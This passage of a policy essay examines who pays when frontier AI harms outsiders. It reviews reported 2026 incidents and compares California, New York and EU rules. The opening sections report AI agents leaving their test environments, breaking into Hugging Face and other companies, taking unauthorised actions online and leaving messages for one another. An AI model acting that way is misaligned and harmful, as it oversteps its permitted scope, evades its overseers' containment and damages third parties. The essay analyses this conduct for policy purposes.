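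Tests run by a government body can also endanger outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. Willison quotes its finding that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, in some cases against real people and organisations. Most of these involved Mythos 5. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

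### The ledger

Neither the developers nor their victims have published how much money the intrusions cost them, and no developer has announced compensation. The table therefore lists the kinds of cost without amounts.

| Developer | Costs to outsiders | Costs to the developer | Legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face: exposed data and credentials, rebuilt machines, forensic specialists. Its users: new access keys. Others: searches and repairs | Paused training, staff moved to security and safety, outside investigators | California lawsuit, state investigations, federal demands for documents. No fine |
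| Anthropic | Copied data and deleted records at one company, stolen credentials at a security company, intrusions at others | Paused tests and some training, a search of about 481 million records, an outside investigation | Federal demands for documents and testimony. No fine |
| Meta | An intrusion at one company | Its own investigation | No fine or lawsuit reported |
| Google | Intrusions at three companies, without damage by Google's account | Not public | No fine or lawsuit reported |

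OpenAI describes its costs as significant, and they may well exceed Hugging Face's. Some of the spending will also protect people outside the company. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers, who should keep tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before each test and tell the model which systems are off limits. Irregular says it has fixed the faults on its side.

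But none of this money reached the victims, and the developers spent it only after the harm was done. Before Anthropic discovered the intrusions in July, its precautions mainly protected its own property. In April it began a company-wide security drive and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. It also limited access to its models' weights and to customer data, and ran the faulty tests on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems. That separation protected Anthropic but not the companies its models attacked, and Anthropic acknowledges that its security work missed tests run by outside firms.

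This is what one would expect when a company suffers from harm to itself but little from harm to strangers. It doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way. Few people had expected a test to become an attack, and OpenAI didn't protect itself either, since its agents took control of one of its own research clusters.

The consequences that developers did face came largely from publicity, and a company can avoid many of them by staying silent. But heavy penalties for testing accidents could lead developers to test less, which would expose outsiders to models whose abilities nobody had measured, so it is better to penalize careless or concealed testing.

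### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may not have been attacks on outsiders.

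The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both of the named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. Either remedy could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000. No court has ruled yet.

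OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other companies' disclosures support this. They also weaken Bonta's claim that the attack resulted from a culture specific to OpenAI, and suggest that the whole industry had too little reason to guard against such accidents. This is hardly a defence of OpenAI, but it is a reason to act against other companies as well.

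Other states have opened inquiries. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection laws. Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI telling it to stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until it could show it had control. On 18 November, Arizona announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other, unnamed companies over what its attorney general called an apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such an investigation need not lead to charges.

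The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, about safety incidents, protective measures, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

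The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that records of the incidents show AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, because the testers told the models to break into a target and did not say which systems were off limits. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents left the exercise to look for its answers. The difference may affect how careless a court finds each company, but the victims had no say in either case.

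Anthropic has already warned investors, in its filing for a public share offering, that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to the design of its models. Congress has so far only applied pressure. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing and containment standards and a duty to disclose incidents.

### Harm after release

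In the testing cases, investigators could eventually name the developer. Crimes that people commit with released models are much harder to trace, and they may become more common. Hugging Face concluded from its own case that AI agents reduce the resources needed to run a long attack with many stages.

In August, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities of its own, and warned that people might then use them for deliberate attacks. OpenAI has an interest in describing the danger as industry-wide, but the intrusions by its rivals' models support that description.

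Victims can rarely tell which company's model an attacker used. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events from its attacker but still could not identify the model. It thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model. It learned the answer only because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

Developers that run models on their own servers can see some of the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. But when someone resells access, the account holder and the attacker are different people. The developer of an open model has even less information, because anyone can download the weights and run them privately.

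Identifying the model would still not settle who caused the harm. Suppose a gang uses one of five equally capable free models to attack a hospital, which loses $1 million. Without that model, the gang would have used another. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though the attack would have been impossible if none of the five models had been released. Each developer also has little reason to withhold its model, since doing so would protect nobody while the other four were available.

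Who should bear the loss also depends on the victim's own security. If a hospital could have stopped the attack with a routine software update, then prevention by the hospital was probably cheaper than keeping a useful model from millions of people. Making developers pay for all such losses would also give hospitals less reason to install updates. But the security a hospital needs depends on how often and how persistently it is attacked. When AI makes attacks cheaper, even a well-run hospital has to spend more to stay as safe as it was, and that spending is a cost to outsiders even if no attack succeeds. The help that AI gives defenders has to be weighed against this cost. Hugging Face used AI to detect its intruder and to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which would usually have taken days.

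### A discovery that costs others money

A model can also burden outsiders merely by finding a weakness in something they use. In July, OpenAI told a software supplier that its models had found previously unknown flaws in the supplier's product. Willison counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff in the supplier's update notes. The supplier had to repair the flaws, and its customers are protected only if they install the update.

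The cost could be far larger. Suppose a developer, while testing an unreleased model, finds a mathematical weakness in cryptography that protects much of the internet. It tells its government first, then announces that the weakness exists but withholds the method. Everyone who relies on that cryptography now has reason to replace it quickly. A bank that had planned to spend $10 million on the change over ten years might have to pay $15 million to finish in two. The discovery would then cost the bank an extra $5 million, and the developer would pay none of it.

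The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused a loss that would not otherwise have occurred. The weakness in the cryptography, by contrast, existed before the developer found it, and a criminal or a hostile government might have found it first. If rivals' models are about as capable, others may find it soon, so an early warning probably does outsiders more good than harm. Withholding the method also gives outsiders time to prepare.

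Such conduct would serve outsiders better than Google's public silence about its intrusions did, but it would still be the developer's choice. Outsiders could not check the developer's assurances and would have to rely on a government that had seen the evidence. Governments also collect intelligence, and this one would learn of the weakness before anyone else.

### Testing, release and the spread of capability

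Frontier AI can harm outsiders in three ways. A model can harm them while the developer or a contractor is testing it. After release, customers or criminals can use the developer's product to do harm. Capability can also spread when rivals match a model, people copy open weights, or a discovery becomes known, and the harm may then come through a system the original developer never made.

A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model to the public would not cover the first route. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a duty to assess it before release would never have applied. One of Anthropic's intrusions also came from an unreleased research model. The rule would apply most directly to the second route and only in part to the third, because it could delay the first open release of a model with a dangerous ability but could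 not recall copies or bind a developer abroad.

Legislators can close the first gap by making duties start when a developer trains a model or begins to use it internally. To prevent accidents like those in Irregular's tests, the duties would also have to cover the outside firms and public bodies that test models for developers.

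## California and New York: from a duty to prevent harm to a duty to disclose

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers starting before they trained a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted weaker laws, which mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish.

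### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human supervision.

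Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards, and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy.

The bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and to take reasonable care to add safeguards, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It prohibited use or release if an "unreasonable risk" remained. The developer made the first judgment without needing official approval, but the attorney general could challenge it in court. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. From 2026, an outside auditor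 would have checked their compliance every year, an idea that later returned in Illinois and Massachusetts.

The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a judge to stop it, even before anyone suffered harm. Fines for breaking the safety rules applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits were $20 million and then $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be far larger.

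Several clauses would have made developers carry more of the risk. The ban on unreasonably risky releases applied whether the likely victims were customers or strangers. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability under it to customers. If a company had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability, a court could make its affiliates pay too, which partly addressed the problem of firms without enough assets to cover damages. But developers did not have to hold insurance, so a catastrophe that cost more than the whole group was worth would still have left some losses unpaid.

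A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If one company improved its precautions, rivals that did not would therefore have faced a greater risk of liability. This would have given developers some reason to match one another on safety as well as on speed.

### The companies' objections and the replies

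OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies know more about weapons and national security. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI proposed no amendments and mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's role and a new state board only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

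If OpenAI's real objection was to state authority, it should have wanted an equally strict federal law. The federal measures it praised in the letter were voluntary commitments, an executive order, and bills to support a federal AI safety institute, research and education. As OpenAI described them, none would have let anyone block a dangerous release. Although OpenAI could endorse only existing bills, it could have asked for a stronger one, as it did when it called for licensing in 2023.

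In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) objected to enforcement before harm occurs and offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. With those changes, until a catastrophe happened, the state would enforce little more than a duty to publish a protocol, follow it and describe it truthfully, with an exception for imminent catastrophic risks. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that safety methods were too immature for a state agency to prescribe. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch.

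Legislators accepted many of these changes. They dropped a planned regulator, narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurs, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to its liability. They kept the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the attorney general's power to seek court orders. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) said it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign.

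One sign of Anthropic's sincerity is that it named the provisions it disliked, proposed replacements and softened its opposition when legislators adopted some of them. It also stood to gain, because it already had a safety policy and a duty to have one would burden it less than rivals without one. The weakness of its July proposal is that a company that cannot pay damages has little to fear from punishment after a catastrophe.

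Meta, which had released the weights of its models for anyone to download, objected to the burden on open models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which a Meta executive, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Critics also feared that start-ups would lose access to free models that they could not afford to train themselves. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener told a sceptical audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

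The final text partly met this objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Another company that retrained the model on a large scale, spending more than $10 million, became responsible for the result. The original developer still had to test how others might modify its model, including by removing the safeguards. This would have been a heavier burden for Meta than for a company that keeps its weights private. But nobody can recall published weights, so an open release also puts more risk on outsiders.

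Sherman also objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote that it would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The bill dealt with the lack of standards by letting each developer write its own protocol and requiring it to take "reasonable care", which meant a company could not be sure in advance what a court would accept. Anthropic argued in its August letter that the lack of established standards was a reason to legislate, because a company that could face greater liability for a weak protocol would have reason to fund research on reducing risk as well as on making models more capable.

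Trade groups went further than the companies. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the bill and objected that it imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That phrase describes the final text poorly, because the bill's central duties required reasonable care and its release ban applied only to unreasonable risks. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms theoretical because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law can prevent the first such event only if it is passed beforehand.

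Elon Musk supported the bill in a post on X, according to a survey of company positions by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The bill would have applied to his company, xAI, once it trained a large enough model. Musk may have been worried about the danger, or he may have welcomed a rule that constrained larger rivals. Posting support takes little effort, so the post doesn't show which motive he had.

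### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

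He rejected several of the industry's arguments. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first objection is a reason to cover more models, which the companies had not asked for. It is also hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and left out more developers by reserving its main duties for companies with large revenues. He could answer that a disclosure law promises less protection and so creates less false security. His point about settings makes sense for AI used in hiring or medicine, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting.

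Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released through the California State Senate.

### SB 53 and the companies' response

Wiener's new bill dropped the release ban, the shutdown duty and the audits, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the risks of using models internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,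 or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

SB 53 also adopts the 15-day deadline for incident reports that Anthropic had requested in 2024. Overall, the law resembles the part of Anthropic's July proposal that applied before a catastrophe, but it omits the part that would have made a developer with a weak protocol share liability afterwards.

Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53, calling it a solid path towards thoughtful governance. It had not fully endorsed SB 1047, which would have required more of it. A year before endorsing SB 53, Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone might leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 goes slightly beyond transparency, because it fines companies that break their own frameworks.

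OpenAI again argued for uniform rules in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which asked California to align with federal and international rules and not to add its own requirements. OpenAI said consistent federal guidelines would help start-ups compete and would preserve America's lead over China. The start-up argument is weak against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Despite the letter, the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public position on the bill.

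TechNet, whose members include Google, opposed SB 53 because disclosure might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The enacted text lets developers redact both. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI.

### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards and allowed fines of up to $30 million.

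Trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute, one group with ties to Google argued that it could conflict with federal policy and restrict AI development too broadly. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, also criticised it. Industry money later went into an election campaign against the bill's sponsor.

After passing the act, legislators agreed to rewrite it, and Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the original version on 19 December 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes her signature as conditional on that agreement. She signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

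Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum, in which she complained that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The trade groups made an overlapping complaint, but this does not prove that their lobbying decided the matter. Legislators could have answered her complaint by defining "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" more closely, but they deleted both duties instead.

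The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, closely follows California's law. The amendments also removed the attorney general's explicit power to seek court orders, cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent and dropped a duty to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, but legislators had removed those before the June vote.

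| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $100 million spent on training | As SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
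| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general |

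A few of New York's changes made the law stricter. The threshold for catastrophic harm fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Developers must now send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will administer the law and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

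### What outsiders can see since January 2026

SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, but checking whether the developer follows it is much harder because that requires knowledge of internal decisions. The law relies heavily on employees for this information, which they report to officials or managers.

Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot use public records to count the reports filed in the law's first year or to learn whether any arrived late. They also cannot see developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help an attacker, but it weakens public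 pressure on developers.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, and only from large developers. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with it.

The 2026 intrusions show how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other damage counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

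The OpenAI incident, in which agents escaped their test environment and left messages for one another, might meet the last definition. Anthropic's cases fit it poorly, because its models mostly treated the real targets as part of the exercise. SB 53 probably would not have required a developer to tell the state about an intrusion of that kind.

New York's amended law uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not help. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined incidents more broadly. Both counted a critical failure of technical controls, or behaviour that no user had requested, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Those definitions would have covered OpenAI's case more clearly, though the reports would have gone to officials and not directly to the public.

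### Whether disclosure changes the incentive to release early

A developer can release a dangerous model without breaking either law if it publishes a modest safety framework, follows it and describes its test results accurately. Existing liability law still applies, but neither statute increases what the company would pay for harm to others.

The fines are also small. For a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine of $1 million equals about 17 hours of revenue. New York's original maximum of $30 million equalled about three weeks. If such a developer earned an extra $20 million by skipping a month of testing it had promised, it would still be $19 million better off after paying one maximum fine under SB 53.

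Penalties for broken promises may also lead companies to promise less. Under both laws, a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could weaken a commitment, release a model and explain the change several weeks later. The report released with the model might reveal the change sooner, and critics could compare the two versions. But neither law requires the new framework to be as protective as the old one.

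Disclosure works best when the people who read it are also the people at risk. Customers who read that a model is dangerous can choose another supplier, but other people the model puts at risk don't have that choice. Investors may react to the danger to those people, but only as far as they expect it to cost the company money.

There is still a good case for disclosure. It puts little burden on companies, and it forces those with no safety plan to write one. It also lets researchers and officials compare methods before legislators write any of them into law. The ban on misleading statements makes a company's claims more credible. Publicity has also changed behaviour. For example, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Wider reporting of testing failures could therefore improve precautions across the industry, which is a strong reason to broaden the definition of an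 incident.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that disclosure could slow a race if it came early enough. But SB 53 lets a developer wait until the day it releases a new AI model to publish its report, and the earlier summaries of internal use are confidential. Rivals therefore learn little from either that would help them slow down together.

Disclosure alone probably does little to discourage an early release when the likely victims are not the developer's customers. It should do more to reduce dangers to customers, and to improve companies whose current practices are poor enough that disclosing them would be embarrassing. From 2027, New York's new office can require developers to report more, but the act gives it no power to block a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

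## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, order a developer to reduce a model's risks or take the model off the market. The California and New York laws give no public authority this power. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

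### How a model comes under the duties

Under Article 51, as published by the European Commission, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the provider (the Act's word for the developer that puts a model on the market) may contest this by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A developer might, for instance, show that an inefficient training run had produced a weak model.

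The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers, among other factors, how many businesses use the model. This partly answers the objection by Hacker and colleagues that the Act identifies danger only inside the most capable models. But the Commission must decide on each model individually, whereas the presumption applies automatically.

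According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the class of models with systemic risk may change as society adapts to stronger models.

### What the provider must do

CSIS counts four duties for these models, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model, using the company's own staff or outsiders
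- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattack

The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike the American state laws, the Act also covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. Providers that publish the weights under an open licence must still meet the four duties.

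These duties are lighter than those in California's vetoed SB 1047, despite the EU's reputation for strictness. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome. EU legislators never seriously considered a mandatory shutdown power like the bill's.

The EU requires more incident reporting than California does. Its definition of a serious incident includes a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody dies and losses stay below $1 billion. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits this definition much better than California's. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other harm to health, rights, property or the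 environment.

### What a breach can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, ignored an order to correct a problem, or refused access to a model. The Commission must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

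A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But 3 per cent of annual turnover is only about 11 days of revenue, so a developer could still profit from an early release if it were worth more than the maximum fine.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market could cost the same developer more than a fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months off the market would cost it about €670 million. The threat of withdrawal works best against companies that run models on their own servers and sell access to them, since a withdrawal order can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Neither a fine nor a withdrawal compensates the people a model has harmed.

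### Lobbying over whether to cover general-purpose models

In 2022 and 2023, legislators debated whether general-purpose models belonged in the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries strict duties and mainly covers uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The Future of Life Institute summarises three companies' positions. Google argued that duties should fall on the companies that build products with a model. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should face strict duties only if someone adapted them for specific uses. It also wanted transparency duties to apply later and limits on its liability. Meta wanted to exclude open models. The institute found no public position from Anthropic or xAI.

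The institute campaigns for stricter rules and relies heavily on press reports, but OpenAI stated its own position in a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which *TIME* published the following year. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not itself a high-risk system.

There is a reasonable case for placing duties on the companies that use a model, because they know things its developer doesn't. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and how its doctors will use the product. But the hospital can't inspect the model's training or fix a fault that every other customer shares. And when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, no customer can be held responsible. Google's and OpenAI's proposals would have moved costs from the two companies to their customers without covering the danger from testing.

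The final Act was a compromise. As the companies had asked, it doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it places additional duties on developers of the most capable ones. Pressure came from national governments as well as company lobbying. CSIS finds that these governments were reluctant from the outset to regulate frontier developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties for these models. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

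### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Because the four duties are broadly worded, much depended on the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

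Outside evaluation was the most contested part of that chapter. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, and companies complained that requiring an outside evaluator went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception spares developers from repeating work for minor updates. Developers could abuse both exceptions because they make the initial judgment about how similar the models are and how hard to search for an evaluator.

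The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, and he predicted that it would hold back the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since its rule on outside evaluation requires more than the Act does. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept. Meta also had a commercial reason to object, because a developer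 that publishes its model weights has little control over what others do with them and so finds it harder to show that it has reduced the risks.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Its objection was therefore not to the rules on catastrophic harm, which is consistent with Elon Musk's support for SB 1047.

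The Commission answered that companies that have not signed the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means, and may receive more requests for information. For xAI, this applies to transparency and copyright. Signing brings a modest legal benefit because the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. They got a delay only to the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, does not change the articles on systemic-risk duties and their fines.

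| Subject | Position after the omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Main duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Main duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Systemic-risk duties, and fines for providers of general-purpose models | No change |

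The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That reason applied less to general-purpose models, which already had a Code and a single enforcer.

One amendment stops the Commission from approving the Code through a formal legal act, which under the original text could have given the Code general validity across the EU. This makes it harder for the Commission to turn the Code into a common standard for companies that refused to sign. The omnibus also strengthens the AI Office. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the office now supervises certain products that developers build on their own models. For those products, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU.

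### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had also planned to make it easier for victims to sue. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the harmful output. The company could then have tried to disprove the link.

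In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. OpenAI had earlier tried to limit liability for general-purpose models, which shows that at least one developer cared about the subject but doesn't prove that developers caused the withdrawal.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers some of these risks. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to personal property or loss of personal data. A hospital that lost money in an AI-assisted attack could not claim under the directive, nor could a company in Hugging Face's position. They would have to rely on ordinary national law and prove both fault and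 causation, often with evidence that only the developer holds.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission prefers to start with these talks and use its formal powers only when they are not enough.

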